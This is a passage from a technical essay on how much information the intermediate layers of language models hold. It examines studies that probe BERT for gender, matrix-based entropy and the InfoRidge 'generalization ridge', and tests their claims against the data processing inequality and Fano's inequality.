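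Taken literally, that would violate the data processing inequality. The last layer is a function of the full state at the layer where compression was worst, so that state must hold at least as much information about gender. BERT-large's last layer had a compression of 23.08, which for two labels means about 0.043 bits per biography. Nearly the whole bit of gender information must therefore have been present at the low point, either spread over the vectors of different words or arranged in a way that was hard for the probe to learn. (The paper defines compression as the online codelength divided by the uniform one, but values like 23.08 make sense only the other way up.)

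By the same arithmetic, one of the debiasing methods removed little gender information. Training BERT-large on text with the gendered words swapped cut compression in the last layer by about half, from 23.08 to 11.98, but this raised the codelength only from 0.043 to 0.083 bits. A probe on that layer could still identify gender almost every time. Applying the same method after pretraining reduced compression only to 20.34.

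### Intermediate layers in newer models

Work on newer models has mostly used measures other than description length. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks, such as classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 percent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores exaggerates the advantage a little. Still, the pattern appeared in decoders, encoders and state-space models, which process text with a running memory instead of attention.

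These scores measure performance with a particular kind of reader, like probe accuracy. To explain them, Skean and colleagues use matrix-based entropy, which measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. It starts from the table of inner products between the vectors, divides that table's eigenvalues by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and computes

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Matrix-based entropy is computed without labels, so it can't measure information about a feature. It isn't a reliable measure of information about the input either. Suppose two equally likely inputs have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix-based entropy is 1 bit. If the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by ten, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits, but the vectors still identify the input, so the mutual information is still 1 bit. One theorem in the paper bounds mutual information by an entropy that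 the paper interprets as matrix-based entropy, and this example shows that the interpretation can fail.

Skean and colleagues found that entropy dips in the middle layers of Pythia, a family of decoders, and stays high in BERT. Four vision transformers improved up to the last layer, while one that predicts an image patch by patch had a dip and did best in the middle. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. That can't be the full explanation, because *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a sharp collapse of the variance into a few directions in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but only a gradual decline in Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, which are also autoregressive.

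*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tested Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B at nine depths. In all three, the accuracy of the intermediate answers peaked well after the most compressed layer, so a dip also doesn't mark the layer where the model's answer is easiest to read. But in Pythia and Qwen, simplifying the activations at the compressed layers disturbed the model's final comparison of possible answers more than simplifying them three layers earlier or later.

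For other features, probes can be least accurate in the middle layers. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) trained probes to identify the language of a text. In decoders, accuracy fell in the middle layers and was high again at the end. Early in training, accuracy was high at every layer, so the dip developed later as the model learned. As with gender, the information can't have disappeared from the full state and come back.

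The position of the peak also varies between models. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) found that most of the 16 language models it tested were easiest to read in the middle or upper-middle layers, but a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and a very small Falcon model peaked unusually early.

### The generalization ridge

In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) use a method called InfoRidge to estimate the mutual information between the last token's vector and the next token. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, the estimate rose with depth, peaked before the final layers and then fell. They call the peak a generalization ridge and argue that the layers there hold information that transfers to new data, while the last layers memorise.

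They tested this on an arithmetic task in which a small GPT-2 had to continue a sequence that counts in equal steps modulo 13, and on sequences with other moduli. To measure each layer's accuracy, they stopped the network at that layer and used its output at that point as the answer.

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, modulus 13 (%) | Accuracy, other moduli (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
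| 8 | 0.1883 | 0.20 | 35.37 |
| 10 | 0.2721 | 53.40 | 56.90 |
| 11 | 0.2475 | 79.17 | 52.67 |
| 12 | 0.0188 | 93.17 | 50.00 |

The estimate can rise and fall across layers without violating the data processing inequality because it covers only the last token's vector. But at layer 12 it is far too low to be Shannon's mutual information. The network computes its answer from this one vector, and with 13 equally common answers, Fano's inequality requires at least 3.1 bits of information for an accuracy of 93.17 percent. Even with the other moduli included, the minimum is about 1.5 bits. The full state at layer 1 must hold at least as much information as the vector at layer 12, so the estimate of 0.0002 at layer 1 is very weak evidence of what the network still has available.

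InfoRidge uses a matrix-based entropy related to the one in Skean and colleagues' work. It scales all vectors to length 1 and measures their similarity with a Gaussian function of fixed width. Suppose two equally common answers have vectors 0.1 apart. The entropy is then about 0.025 bits, although the vectors identify the answer and so hold a full bit about it. If GPT-2's last layer packs its vectors closely together, the estimate would be far too low for the same reason. Chang and colleagues found the same trend with two other similarity functions, but those also depend on the distances between vectors.

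The accuracies are better evidence for a division of labour between the layers. From layer 10 to layer 12, accuracy rises by 40 points on modulus 13, the one used in training, and falls by 7 points on the others. Chang and colleagues also froze the network's weights and trained only one multiplier for each layer's contribution. Training the multipliers on other moduli gave the last layers less weight than training them on modulus 13. It also raised accuracy on the other moduli from 39.3 to 65.4 percent and lowered accuracy on modulus 13 from 100 to 71.8 percent. The last layers seem to specialise in the training task, which they can do without losing information about the answer.
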